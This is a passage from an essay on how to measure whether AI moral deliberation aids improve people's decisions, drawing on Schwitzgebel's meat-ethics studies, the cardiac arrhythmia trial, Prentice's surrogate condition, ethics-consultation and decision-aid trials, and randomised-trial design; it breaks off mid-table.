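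Measures of values-congruent choice are more demanding, because they compare what people know and want with what they do. Theresa Marteau and colleagues introduced a well-known version in their 2001 research on prenatal screening for Down's syndrome. They classed each woman's knowledge as good or poor and her attitude to having the test as positive or negative, then recorded whether she had it. Only two of the eight possible combinations count as an informed choice. In both, the woman has good knowledge, and she either wants the test and has it or does not want it and declines.

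The matching is simple here because the attitude is about the test itself. Moral values such as loyalty or safety are more general, and almost any decision can fit them. If the pharmacist ranks loyalty first, staying silent fits, but so does persuading the colleague to own up before someone else finds out. Researchers would have to settle which choices fit which values before seeing anyone's decision, because a chatbot, or a researcher hoping to find a match, can argue for nearly any match afterwards.

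### Tests of moral reasoning

Psychologists have tried to measure moral reasoning directly. James Rest built the best-known test, the Defining Issues Test, in the 1970s. He based it on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral thinking develops in stages. In this theory, people first think about punishment and personal advantage, then about rules and social approval, and may eventually reason from principles that a whole society could accept.

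In one of the test's stories, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. People read twelve considerations, rate the importance of each and rank the top four, which earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The main score is the share of points that goes to considerations based on principles. Someone who ranked such considerations first and third would earn 4 + 2 = 6 of the 10 points for that story, or 60%. A few of the considerations are meaningless but sound impressive, which helps catch people who choose whatever sounds clever.

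The score doesn't depend on whether someone thinks Heinz should steal the drug, so people who disagree about the answer can both do well. This is an advantage when nobody can agree on the right decision. But the scoring depends on a view about which moral considerations are the most mature. If the daughter thinks mainly about what she owes this particular man, she could score lower than someone who thinks about the social contract. In 1983 Nicholas Emler and colleagues found that conservative students could raise their scores by answering as they thought a left-wing radical would, which suggests that the test partly measures political outlook.

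An aid could also raise scores just by teaching people to recognise the vocabulary of principles. Researchers have to look at behaviour to find out whether that changes anything outside the test.

### What people do

Few researchers measure moral decisions directly. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) cite a review of ethics teaching in the sciences in which nearly all the studies had measured moral reasoning, attitudes or knowledge, often with the Defining Issues Test. Schwitzgebel and his colleagues wanted to know whether an ordinary philosophy class could change what students bought for lunch. Cokelet and Singer predicted that students would buy less meat after studying the ethics of eating it, while Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable difference.

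Researchers enrolled 1,332 students from four large classes at the University of California, Riverside. During one week, about half the students read an article against eating meat and discussed it for fifty minutes with a teaching assistant. The rest did the same with an article on giving to charity. Both groups could also watch a campaigning video. About a week later, the students filled in an anonymous questionnaire and received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant. The researchers later obtained 13,642 receipts for 495 students who had paid for food with their student cards. They left purchases under $4.99 out of one main analysis because these were mostly snacks and drinks.

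| Measure | Charity group | Meat group |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 29% | 43% |
| Planned to choose other food when available | 37% | 42% |
| Purchases of $4.99 or more that contained meat, before and after the class | 52%, then 52% | 52%, then 45% |
| Vouchers spent on a vegetarian or vegan item | 10% | 10% |

Schwitzgebel was wrong about the receipts. Meat purchases seem to have fallen because many students ate slightly less meat, as the researchers could find only one who had clearly become vegetarian. Judged by the vouchers alone, the class would have seemed to have no effect, but students used only a third of them, and the estimate was uncertain enough to hide a difference of about six points, nearly as big as the change in the receipts.

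Students' opinions only weakly predicted what they bought. The correlation between thinking factory-farmed meat unethical and the share of a student's purchases that contained meat was −0.13, so differences in opinion accounted for less than 2% of the variation in that share. Even the students' stated plans accounted for only about 5%.

The study has weaknesses. Students did not choose their group by topic, but the assignment was only partly random, and every teaching assistant for the meat classes was a vegetarian who had volunteered for the topic. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a repeat of the work with mostly non-vegetarian assistants. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 23% among 113 students with receipts, and stayed at about 30% among 226 students who had not taken the classes. The same article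 describes a study by Jalil and colleagues at Occidental College, in which a talk on the climate and health effects of meat cut students' meat purchases from about 58% to 54%. Meat purchases had roughly returned to their original level by the end of the year, so a trial that stopped after a month would have overstated the benefit.

Ethicists seem to behave about as well as other philosophers, though they might be expected to behave very well if one class can change behaviour. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) compared the two groups on 17 measures, including voting, giving blood, returning library books and slamming doors during conference talks. Ethicists fell short of the supposed norm in 20.8% of 8,477 observations and other philosophers in 21.1% of 9,568. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.5 percentage points in the ethicists' favour to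 0.8 against them.

Among the ethicists, 60% said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers, though the ethicists were somewhat more likely to report never eating it. People's accounts of their own conduct can also be very inaccurate. Schwitzgebel and Rust sent professors emails that appeared to come from students, and those who claimed to answer at least 98% of student emails answered 64.3% of these, according to BioEdge (2025).

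The two sets of findings are compatible. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that students may change because a class alters their idea of what other people do, while ethicists go on behaving like their colleagues. Ethicists may also have already changed as undergraduates. People were not randomly assigned to become ethicists, so the comparison cannot show how studying ethics affected them. Still, given these results, I find it hard to treat better moral opinions as a safe sign of better conduct.

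Behaviour has its own limits as a measure. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer chose to study meat eating partly because most philosophers who write about it think it better to eat less factory-farmed meat, so they could call a reduction an improvement. There is no such agreement about whether the pharmacist should report the colleague. Many moral decisions also leave no record, and studying the ones that do can require researchers to look at data people did not expect them to see, as in the meat study, where the students never learned that anyone had examined their purchases.

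### The drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

Researchers use a surrogate outcome when the result they care about is rare, slow or hard to record. They might measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. This saves years when it works, but a treatment can improve the surrogate and still harm the patient.

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Survivors with these extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so it was reasonable to hope that drugs that suppressed the beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first gave 2,309 patients one or more of three drugs and checked the effect with a portable heart recorder. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 patients (75%). Only these patients entered the main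 trial, where they were randomly assigned to receive an active drug or a placebo.

Judging by their heart recordings, every patient in the comparison had already responded well. The researchers then stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reports the deaths over an average of ten months among 432 patients on encainide and 425 on its placebo, and 323 on flecainide and 318 on its placebo.

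| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Patients on the drugs died at 2.4 times the rate of those on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The largest excess was in deaths from irregular heartbeat, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, and the researchers could not explain why.

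Measuring more outcomes would not necessarily have revealed the danger either. The two groups did not differ in fainting, angina, heart failure or further non-fatal heart attacks. If the trial had measured all of these but not deaths, the drugs would have seemed to do no harm while controlling the heartbeat.

### Prentice's condition

In 1989, the year of the preliminary report, the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out what it would take for a surrogate to stand in for the true outcome. Let Z be the treatment a person receives, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. The surrogate must tell us something about the true outcome, and it must also satisfy

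f(T|S,Z) = f(T|S).

Here f(T|S) is the distribution of true outcomes among people with the same value of the surrogate. The equation means that once we know someone's surrogate result, knowing which treatment they had does not help us predict their true outcome. The surrogate must therefore capture the treatment's entire effect on the true outcome.

To see why this matters, split the results of a treatment by the value of the surrogate:

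f(T|Z) = Σₛ f(T|S=s, Z) × f(S=s|Z).

If Prentice's condition holds, the first term on the right no longer depends on Z, so the treatment can change outcomes only by changing people's surrogate values. In the heart trial, S was the number of extra beats and T was survival. The drugs reduced extra beats, so if fewer extra beats always went with a lower risk of death, the condition implied that deaths would fall. Deaths rose, so the condition was false, and the drugs must have affected survival in some way that the count of extra beats did not capture.

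Suppose researchers test a deliberation aid by asking people to explain their decisions in writing. Graders who do not know who used the aid rate each argument as strong or weak. Let T be whether the person avoided a serious error, such as relying on a false belief about the options. Prentice's condition requires that, among people with equally strong arguments, those who used the aid avoided serious errors as often as those who did not.

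It is easy to see how this could fail. The numbers below are invented, with 100 people in each group.

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a strong argument | 40 | 90 |
| Of these, avoided a serious error | 32 (80%) | 54 (60%) |
| Wrote a weak argument | 60 | 10 |
| Of these, avoided a serious error | 30 (50%) | 5 (50%) |
| All who avoided a serious error | 62 | 59 |

In the left-hand column, strong arguments go with good decisions. If the same link held with the aid, 0.8 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 = 77 people would avoid a serious error. Only 59 do, fewer than without the aid, although more than twice as many people write strong arguments. The link no longer holds because the chatbot supplies good prose to people who have not done the thinking that usually produces it.

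A surrogate can also miss a benefit. The daughter might learn about paid help at home from an aid and change her decision completely without getting any better at explaining it.

The meat studies may contain a real case of this kind. In the 2023 study, half the classes watched a film with footage from factory farms. Afterwards, 51% of those students agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 56% of the students who had not seen it. But the share of purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 21% in the film group and only from 30% to 25% in the other. If opinion had been a perfect proxy for buying, the film group's meat purchases should not have fallen further than the other group's. The samples were too small to be sure that the film made a difference.

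Researchers also have to check surrogates for each type of aid. Written arguments might be a decent guide to decisions when people use a Socratic questioner that never drafts anything, but nearly useless when they use a general-purpose chatbot that will write the whole explanation on request.

Checking Prentice's condition requires data on the true outcome. Researchers in the heart trial could count deaths, but researchers who study moral decisions can check argument ratings only against narrower outcomes, such as errors of fact or harm to the people affected. These checks can identify bad surrogates, but a rating that passes them could still miss whatever else makes a decision better.

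### Testing the adviser and testing its effect

Testing a chatbot is much easier than testing what it does to people. Most benchmarks of models' moral abilities present a situation and check the model's verdict against an answer key. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) object that a model can reach the right verdict by matching patterns in its training data, and will then be unreliable in unfamiliar cases. Their objection is to using the verdict as a proxy for sound reasoning.

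The AMAeval benchmark is for models that are supposed to help people deliberate. It is based on an account of what a good assistant would do with a moral problem. The assistant works out which actions are open to the user and the likely consequences of each. It then derives rules for the particular situation from abstract values such as loyalty, because no simple rule like "do not lie" seems to hold everywhere. Finally, it judges whether the consequences of each action are consistent with those rules.

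For the pharmacist, loyalty might become "give the colleague a chance to explain before going to a manager". Talking to the colleague first would satisfy that rule, but an anonymous report would not. The benchmark assesses the chain of reasoning as well as the conclusion. The open models that Galatolo and colleagues tested varied considerably and were weakest at abductive reasoning, which means working out the most plausible interpretation when nothing follows strictly from the premises. Models have improved a great deal since, so these scores are probably out of date.

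A benchmark like this is similar to a laboratory assay that tests whether a compound kills bacteria in a dish. Assays are useful because they are quick and repeatable, and they eliminate most of the useless compounds before anyone takes them. But many compounds that work in a dish fail in patients, because the body breaks them down or they damage something else. A model that reasons well may likewise fail to help the pharmacist, who might skim the reasoning, accept the recommendation and learn nothing.

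Galatolo and colleagues argue that an assistant can bring about real moral improvement only by exposing people to correct and convincing moral reasoning. That may be right, but AMAeval does not test this claim because it has no human participants. The evidence on ethicists gives some reason to doubt it, since few people are exposed to more careful moral reasoning than ethicists, and they seem to behave about as well as their colleagues.

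An aid might also help its user despite doing badly on a benchmark. An opposing partner such as CONSIDER might argue for a view that is wrong, and the user might think more clearly after working out why, but the partner would do badly on a benchmark that rewarded correct conclusions. It makes sense to use benchmarks to screen out aids that get facts wrong, miss obvious options or flatter the user, and to help choose which of the remaining aids deserve a trial, but benchmarks can't replace the trial.

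### Agreeing on a core set of outcomes

If every research team picks its own measures, nobody can combine the results, and teams may be tempted to report whichever measure came out best. Medical researchers address this with core outcome sets. Each set is a short list of outcomes that every trial of treatments for a given condition should measure and report, though researchers can add others. Rheumatologists began work on one of the earliest in 1992, and since 2010 an international initiative called COMET has collected these sets and encouraged their development.

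The organisers usually begin by listing everything that earlier trials have measured and adding whatever patients raise in interviews. Patients, clinicians and researchers then rate each outcome from 1 to 9 in a Delphi survey, a series of anonymous rounds in which people see how others answered and can revise their own ratings. Organisers commonly keep an outcome if at least 70% of each group rate it 7 or higher and fewer than 15% rate it 3 or lower. Doubtful cases are decided at a meeting. The organisers choose an instrument to measure each outcome only after the list is final, which helps to prevent outcomes from being chosen because a convenient questionnaire already exists.

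It matters who helps choose the outcomes. Rheumatologists had been measuring pain, swollen joints and disability for years before patients joined their meetings in 2002 and pointed out that fatigue was among the worst parts of rheumatoid arthritis. Fatigue later became a recommended outcome.

The set below is a proposal for deliberation aids, and no such process has tested it.

| Proposed outcome | How to record it | When |
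|---|---|---|
| Serious errors of fact | Check the person's beliefs about the options against the facts | At the decision |
| Fit with the person's values | Record the values before the trial begins, and fix the matching rule in advance | At the decision |
| What the person did | Use records or another person's account where possible | 3 months |
| How the people affected fared | Ask them, and report each effect separately | 3 and 12 months |
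| The person's later verdict | Ask after presenting the best case for the other choice | 12 months |
| Judgment without the aid | Give a new case, and have graders who don't know who used the aid look for missed facts and people | 12 months |

Four of these outcomes come from standards that people with different moral theories could share. The outcome on actions is included because researchers could learn so little about the students' lunches from their plans. The last is meant to detect moral deskilling, which would not show up in any measure that people complete with the aid available.

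The proposal leaves out decisional conflict, changes of opinion and ratings of argument quality. Trials could still report them, since they may help explain why an aid worked, but none should count as success on its own. The proposal also doesn't use a panel of ethicists to grade the final decision, because the panelists would often disagree.

The effect on other people will probably be the hardest outcome to defend in a consensus process, because it is expensive and awkward to measure. Someone would have to contact the pharmacist's colleague without revealing that the pharmacist had considered reporting them. But the colleague, the patients who depend on the stock and the father in the care home have the most to lose from bad advice, and they do not use the chatbot themselves. If only developers, researchers and satisfied users choose the outcomes, they may well choose something easier to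 measure.

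## What trials of human help with ethical decisions found

Hospitals offered help with ethical decisions long before people turned to chatbots for it, and researchers have tested two kinds. Ethics consultants advise staff and families who disagree about a patient's care, and patient decision aids help people choose between treatments. A quarter of a century of trials has not established whether ethics consultation works, but there is good evidence that decision aids are useful in several ways. AI deliberation aids resemble decision aids in some ways and ethics consultation in others.

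### Ethics consultation in intensive care

Suppose a woman of 70 is on a ventilator after a severe stroke. Her son wants the doctors to do everything they can, but the doctors think further treatment is pointless. A nurse calls the hospital's ethics consultant, who reviews the medical facts, asks what the woman valued, explains the relevant law and hospital policy, and tries to help the son and the doctors agree on a plan.

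Ethics consultation spread well before anyone ran a randomised trial of it. *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2014) cites a 1983 report that only 1% of US hospitals with more than 400 beds had an ethics committee. A later survey found that every hospital of that size offered consultation.

Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published the largest trial in 2003. They randomly assigned 551 intensive-care patients at seven US hospitals, whose care involved a conflict over values, to ethics consultation (278) or usual care (273). Death rates did not clearly differ between the groups. Among patients who died in hospital, those in the consultation group had spent about three fewer days there, including 1.4 fewer in intensive care. AHRQ, the US agency that funded the trial, reported that 87% of the staff, patients and relatives interviewed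 found the consultations helpful. It also said the similar death rates should reassure people that consultation was not a subterfuge for "pulling the plug".

### Whether fewer days are better

Schneiderman and his colleagues called treatment "nonbeneficial" if the patient died before leaving hospital. But nobody at the bedside knew for certain who would die. If the woman with the stroke had recovered, the same days on the ventilator would have saved her life.

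*Ethical case interventions for adult patients*, a Cochrane systematic review (Schildmann, Nadolny and colleagues, 2019), notes among other doubts that patients may have wanted some of the treatment. One patient might want every available day, or enough time for a daughter to fly home. Another might have dreaded dying on a machine, and would benefit from three fewer days on one. A consultant who pressured families until they gave in could produce the same figures as one who found out what patients wanted.

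Even death is not clearly a bad outcome in these trials, because some intensive-care patients would rather die sooner without life support. To interpret the figures for days or deaths, researchers would need a record of each patient's wishes. Schildmann and colleagues suggest that future trials compare the care people received at the end of life with their documented wishes.

### Counting only the patients who died

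The result also has a statistical weakness. Random assignment makes the two whole groups comparable, but the people in each group who later die may not be, because the consultation may have affected who died.

In the consultation group 173 of 276 patients died (63%), compared with 156 of 270 in the usual-care group (58%). A gap of this size could easily arise by chance. But suppose that 159 people in the consultation group would have died anyway, after an average of 20 days, and that the other 14 died on day 5 because their families agreed to stop treatment that would have saved them. The average stay among the dead would then be

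(159 × 20 + 14 × 5) ÷ 173 = 18.8 days.

If the average in the usual-care group was 20 days, consultation would appear to have spared dying patients more than a day of useless treatment, even though it had caused 14 deaths and changed nothing for the other patients. These lengths of stay are invented, and nothing suggests that this happened, but comparing only the patients who died cannot rule it out.

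Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing everyone they assigned. *Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Minimizing Physical Restraints Use in Intensive Care Units*, an overview of earlier reviews, describes a review of several ways of helping relatives decide, including ethics consultation. That review found that intensive-care stays were about two days shorter among patients who died, but no shorter among patients as a whole.

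### Four trials and 41 outcomes

Schildmann and colleagues searched for controlled studies up to September 2018 and found four randomised trials with 1,165 patients, all in intensive care. Schneiderman ran two of them. In a third, led by Andereck, an ethicist visited every patient who had been in intensive care for five days, whether or not there was a conflict. Chen and colleagues ran the fourth in Taiwan.

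| Trial | Patients with data on deaths | Died, with consultation | Died, with usual care | Intensive-care days among those who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneiderman, 2000 | 70 | 60% | 60% | 9 fewer |
| Schneiderman, 2003 | 546 | 63% | 58% | 1.4 fewer |
| Andereck, 2014 | 384 | 32% | 25% | No difference |
| Chen, 2014 | 62 | 79% | 72% | Not reported separately |

When the trials are combined, the risk of death is about 10% higher with consultation (95% interval from 1% lower to 23% higher). Schildmann and colleagues thought the evidence was too weak to say whether consultation affects deaths.

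Before looking at the results, Schildmann and colleagues chose four main outcomes: decisional conflict, moral distress (the distress of being unable to do what one thinks right), patients' involvement in decisions, and quality of life. None of the trials measured any of the four directly, though together they used 41 different outcome criteria. Schildmann and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet determine whether ethics consultation is effective.

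The people who answered questionnaires mostly liked the consultations, although about 29% of relatives in Schneiderman's two trials found them stressful. In Andereck's trial, 75% of patients and relatives in the consultation group were satisfied with the care, compared with 84% in the usual-care group. Among staff, 86% were satisfied in the consultation group and 81% in the usual-care group. Both differences could be due to chance, but Schildmann and colleagues raise the possibility that a service provided by the hospital tends to please the hospital's staff.

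The nearest thing to a result on decisional conflict comes from Chen's trial, which recorded whether the people involved reached a consensus about the patient's care. They did for 28 of the 33 patients in the consultation group and only 7 of the 29 in the usual-care group. The risk ratio for reaching consensus, which is the share in the consultation group divided by the share in the usual-care group, is therefore about 3.5. The abstract of the Cochrane review describes an increase in consensus but gives a risk ratio of 0.20, which readers could take to mean that consensus was much rarer with consultation. That figure is the ratio for *failing* to reach consensus, (5 ÷ 33) ÷ (22 ÷ 29).

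Chen and colleagues defined consensus differently in the two groups, which makes this apparently large benefit hard to interpret. With usual care, the family and staff had to agree on an option, while with consultation, somebody only had to follow one of the consultant's suggestions. The staff who reported the result also knew which patients had received a consultation. Even with a single definition, agreement would be a doubtful measure of success, since the son and the doctors might agree on something the patient would have hated. Chen and colleagues point out that an earlier list of goals for ethics consultation began with "ethicality", and that nobody had reported an instrument to measure it.

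### Later trials and moral case deliberation

Researchers have since run more controlled trials of ethics support, mostly for staff. The largest, reported in *Coaching doctors to improve ethical decision-making in adult hospitalized patients* (Benoit, De Pauw and colleagues, 2024), tested coaching for doctors at Ghent University Hospital. Ten departments began four months of coaching in a random order, so those still waiting served as the comparison. The main question was whether coached doctors would write more orders not to intubate or resuscitate patients whose treatment at least two staff members thought excessive.

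The researchers needed 605 such patients, but staff flagged only 125, and 83 entered the main analysis. Many nurses said their attention had faded or they feared blaming doctors. Doctors wrote an order for 11 of the 37 patients in the coached group and 9 of the 46 in the other group, too few to establish much. The coached group had more orders in an analysis of all 6,614 eligible patients (3.4% against 1.9%), but the researchers decided on that analysis only after the shortfall. Staff ratings of the ethical climate did not improve. Benoit and colleagues acknowledge that a written order is only a proxy for what patients would choose.

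There is even less evidence on how moral case deliberation (facilitated group discussion) affects patients. Haan, van Gurp and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of moral case deliberation in healthcare settings*, reviewed 25 papers, most of which relied on participants' self-reports. Staff reported feeling relieved and understanding their colleagues better, but there was little evidence of any effect on care.

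Two randomised trials have followed. *Effect of Structural Moral Case Deliberation on Burnout Symptoms* (Kok, Zegers and colleagues, 2023) tested regular deliberation among intensive-care staff in the Netherlands. It had little effect on emotional exhaustion, according to a summary in *Individual-Focused Interventions for Physician Burnout*. *Effects of ethics communication in health care* (Brännström, Isaksson and Fischer Grönlund, 2025) tested similar monthly discussions on nine wards in Sweden. Among the 58 people who completed the study, moral distress was no lower overall in the discussion group, though that group rated their ward's ethical climate more highly. Participants in the Swedish trial knew which group they were in. Neither trial was designed to find out whether patients did better.

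*A two-center pilot study on the effects of clinical ethics support*, a small Swiss study, reports that the share of patients whom staff put in seclusion fell from 16.7% to 9.6% on two psychiatric wards that introduced monthly deliberation. There was no comparison group, so something else may have caused the fall. Seclusion seems a better outcome to measure than how people felt about the discussions, because staff can record it directly and most people would prefer less of it if patients and staff stay safe.

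### What patient decision aids achieved

A man with early prostate cancer may be able to choose between surgery, radiotherapy and regular monitoring. A patient decision aid tells him he has a choice, gives him the evidence on the benefits and harms of each option, and helps him work out how much he minds, say, incontinence compared with the worry of leaving a cancer in place.

The latest Cochrane review of these tools, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions. The trials compared the aids with usual care, which could mean general information, material on another topic or nothing.

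| Outcome | Result with a decision aid | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Informed choice that fits the person's values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 |
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 |
| Feeling uninformed | 10 points lower out of 100 | 58 |
| Unclear about own values | 7.9 points lower out of 100 | 55 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 |
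| Regret | No clear difference | 22 |

If 30 in 100 people would make a choice that matches their values with usual care, a risk ratio of 1.75 means about 52 would do so with an aid. The 95% interval, 1.44 to 2.13, corresponds to 43 to 64 people. The reviewers had moderate certainty in this result and high certainty in the others in the table.

The score in the first row counts only informed choices, so an aid can raise it by teaching facts, even if people's choices fit their values no better than before. Only 21 of the 209 trials contributed to this result, while 107 contributed to the result on knowledge, which is much easier to measure.

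There was no clear difference in regret between people who used the aids and those who did not, though one might expect less regret if the aids led many more people to choices that suited them. People in both groups may have come to accept whatever they chose, or the aids may have improved the way people decided without often changing their choice.

### Why only one of the fields built up evidence

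Researchers have an agreed description of the decision aids they test. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards group began work in 2003 and published its first checklist in 2006, after a Delphi survey of researchers, clinicians, patients and policymakers. The checklist covers, among other things, whether an aid describes all the options, gives their benefits and harms in equal detail, presents probabilities fairly and discloses who paid for it. A later version separates the features a tool must have to count as a decision aid from those it needs in order to avoid serious bias.

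The standards also cover what an aid should achieve. The 2024 review took its main outcomes from them, and enough trials had measured the same outcomes for the reviewers to combine the results. Ethics consultation has no such agreed outcomes. *Clinical ethics consultations* (Bell, Salis and colleagues, 2022) found 48 studies that differed in the outcomes they reported and seldom used validated measures. It recommends developing a core outcome set for the field.

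A booklet is also easier to standardize than an ethics consultation. Researchers in Ottawa and Sydney can give patients the same pages, but a consultation may involve one person or a whole committee, and the consultant may recommend an answer, mediate a dispute or just keep the discussion going. If two trials of consultation get different results, it is hard to tell whether they tested the same thing.

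Finally, decision aids deal with predefined choices that come up constantly. Seventeen of the trials were about colorectal cancer screening. The requests in Chen's trial ranged from resuscitation to quarrels among the staff, and usually involved more than one issue. Consultations are also rare. Chen and colleagues cite a survey in which the median US hospital performed three a year. At that rate, such a hospital would need nearly two centuries to enrol as many patients as Schneiderman did. This rarity may explain the shortage of trials as well as any of the other reasons does.

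AI deliberation aids have plenty of users. They are also more repeatable than consultants, at least in principle. A research team could fix one version of a prototype such as CONSIDER, share it with other teams and keep full transcripts, so that anyone could check what the users received. A commercial chatbot is harder to keep constant because its maker keeps updating it.

The aids are closer to ethics consultation in their standards and outcomes. Their builders have no common checklist and, as Hohnen-Ford and colleagues showed, do not agree on what the tools are for. Only some questions involve a defined choice. The daughter who asked whether to move her father had a fairly clear one, unlike someone who asks a chatbot whether they have been a bad friend.

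### Why open moral questions are harder

A medical decision aid can list the options because doctors already know them, but in a moral problem the best option may be one that nobody has thought of yet. A booklet for the pharmacist with two columns, "report" and "stay silent", would have left out talking to the colleague first. It also could not have filled the columns with percentages, because trials can estimate how many men become incontinent after surgery but not how bad it is to betray a friend.

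The standards also require balance, which makes sense when every option is medically acceptable and the right one depends on the patient, but less sense when one of the options is wrong. If the pharmacist's colleague had been stealing painkillers from patients, an aid that gave equal space to keeping quiet would be a bad one. Checking whether an aid for moral questions is balanced therefore requires first deciding which questions have more than one acceptable answer, and people disagree about that too.

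The man with prostate cancer will live with the side effects himself, so his preferences are a good guide to whether he chose well. The pharmacist's values are a poorer guide because the decision mostly affects the colleague and the patients. The pharmacist may also still be working out what to value, in which case there are no settled preferences for the choice to match.

These difficulties are smaller for some moral decisions, such as whether to move a parent with dementia into care, which thousands of families face. The main options are known, researchers can collect facts about falls, costs and how people settle, and the parent can often still say something about how the move has gone. An aid for this decision could borrow most of the checklist and several of the outcomes from patient decision aids, if researchers added the effects on the parent. A trial of such an aid would be a much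 easier place to start than a trial of moral advice in general.

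## How to design a trial of an AI deliberation aid

After the Second World War, Britain could afford only a small supply of streptomycin, a new antibiotic that killed tuberculosis bacteria in the test tube. Some patients recovered from tuberculosis of the lungs without any drug, so doctors could not treat a few people, watch them improve and conclude that streptomycin worked. The Medical Research Council therefore assigned 55 patients to streptomycin and bed rest, and 52 to the standard treatment, bed rest alone.

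Many researchers regard the MRC's trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, published in 1948, as the first properly conducted randomised trial in medicine, and much of its design would suit an AI deliberation aid. Within six months, 4 patients in the streptomycin group and 15 in the other group (14 in other accounts) had died, according to *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* by Crofton (2004), who had helped to run the trial at a London hospital as a young doctor. *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* (Kerantzas and Jacobs, 2017) reports that X-rays showed considerable improvement in 51% of the patients on streptomycin and 8% of the others.

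### What the sealed envelopes prevented

When a doctor proposed a patient, a central office decided whether the patient was suitable before anyone opened the next numbered envelope for that hospital. The envelope held a card marked S for streptomycin or C for control. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill had used random numbers to set the order of the cards, and the doctors did not know the order.

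In an earlier MRC trial of a serum for pneumonia, doctors were supposed to give the serum to every second patient, but the groups came out so unequal in size that some doctors must have broken the rule. A doctor who knows that the next patient will go without serum can hold back someone who looks very ill and enter a healthier patient instead, which makes the treated group sicker from the start. Chalmers (2010), in *Why the 1948 MRC trial of streptomycin used treatment allocation*, argues that Hill turned to random numbers mainly to stop doctors from knowing which treatment came next, not because of statistical theory.

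Researchers call this *allocation concealment*. It protects the groups while people are joining them, whereas blinding protects the results afterwards.

Recruiters have worked out concealed treatment assignments by holding envelopes up to the light, comparing their weights and opening them early, according to *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials* (Paludan-Müller, Laursen and Hróbjartsson, 2016). At a series of workshops on trial methods, about half of more than 400 participants recalled a case of someone working out the assignments. Some recruiters wanted the neediest patients to get the treatment they thought best, which would make that treatment look worse. Others wanted to show that a treatment worked. A 1995 study found that poorly concealed trials exaggerated treatment effects by 41% on average, but a later overview of seven such studies put the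 figure at 7%. The average may be small partly because the bias can run in either direction.

Suppose social workers invite families to join a trial of an aid for deciding whether to move a parent with dementia into a care home. A social worker who knew that the next family would get the aid might choose one that was struggling, or one that was good with computers. To prevent this, a computer should assign each family to a group only after the family has agreed to take part and answered the opening questions.

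### Who takes part and what they are deciding

The closest precedent for this trial is a study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions to help them choose a problem from their own life. Most then discussed the problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants what they had done and how they felt.

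The trial tested personal advice. Participants might have asked how to sleep better or whether to change jobs, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone's moral reasoning improved. But unlike in most experiments on moral advice, the participants brought real problems and could act on the advice.

Researchers can also give participants a real decision to make. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with a chatbot, some with another participant, and some with no one. A donation is easy to measure and everyone faces the same choice, but few of these people would have sought advice about it on their own.

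The dementia trial should enrol families who have not yet decided but expect to within a few months. Before assigning them to groups, researchers should record what each family believes about the options, what it cares about and which way it is leaning. Maier and colleagues asked for an initial preference only in the two groups that received advice. Those groups therefore differed from the no-advice group both in naming an initial figure and in talking to someone. Asking everyone for an initial figure would have removed the first difference. It would also have made the comparison more precise, because people's initial figures strongly predicted their final ones.

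### What the aid does

A chatbot trial has to specify the exact model version, the chatbot's instructions, the information it receives about the user, the length of the conversation and any filter on its replies, just as a drug trial specifies the dose.

Luettgau and colleagues tested the 13 May 2024 version of GPT-4o with eight sets of instructions, covering every combination of three choices: whether to stress safety, whether to give specific actions, and whether to give the model the user's personal details. This factorial design needs fewer participants than three separate trials because every person who receives advice contributes to all three comparisons. Only personal details made a reliable difference, raising the share of people who said they followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

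A second, smaller model checked each reply for harmful advice, and GPT-4o rewrote any flagged replies. The results therefore apply to GPT-4o with this filter, which ordinary users did not have.

Researchers also need to save the conversations, because the instructions given to a model are a poor guide to the advice people receive. When Maier and colleagues asked their model directly how to split the £97, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount to a participant in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers suggested. Testing the model only by itself would have led researchers to expect much more demanding advice.

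### What the comparison group receives

The ninth group in the AI Security Institute's trial talked to GPT-4o about hobbies or interests for the same 20 minutes. Without this group, the trial could easily have led to the wrong conclusions.

| Result among people who discussed a personal problem | Likely conclusion without a comparison group | Result in the hobby group |
|---|---|---|
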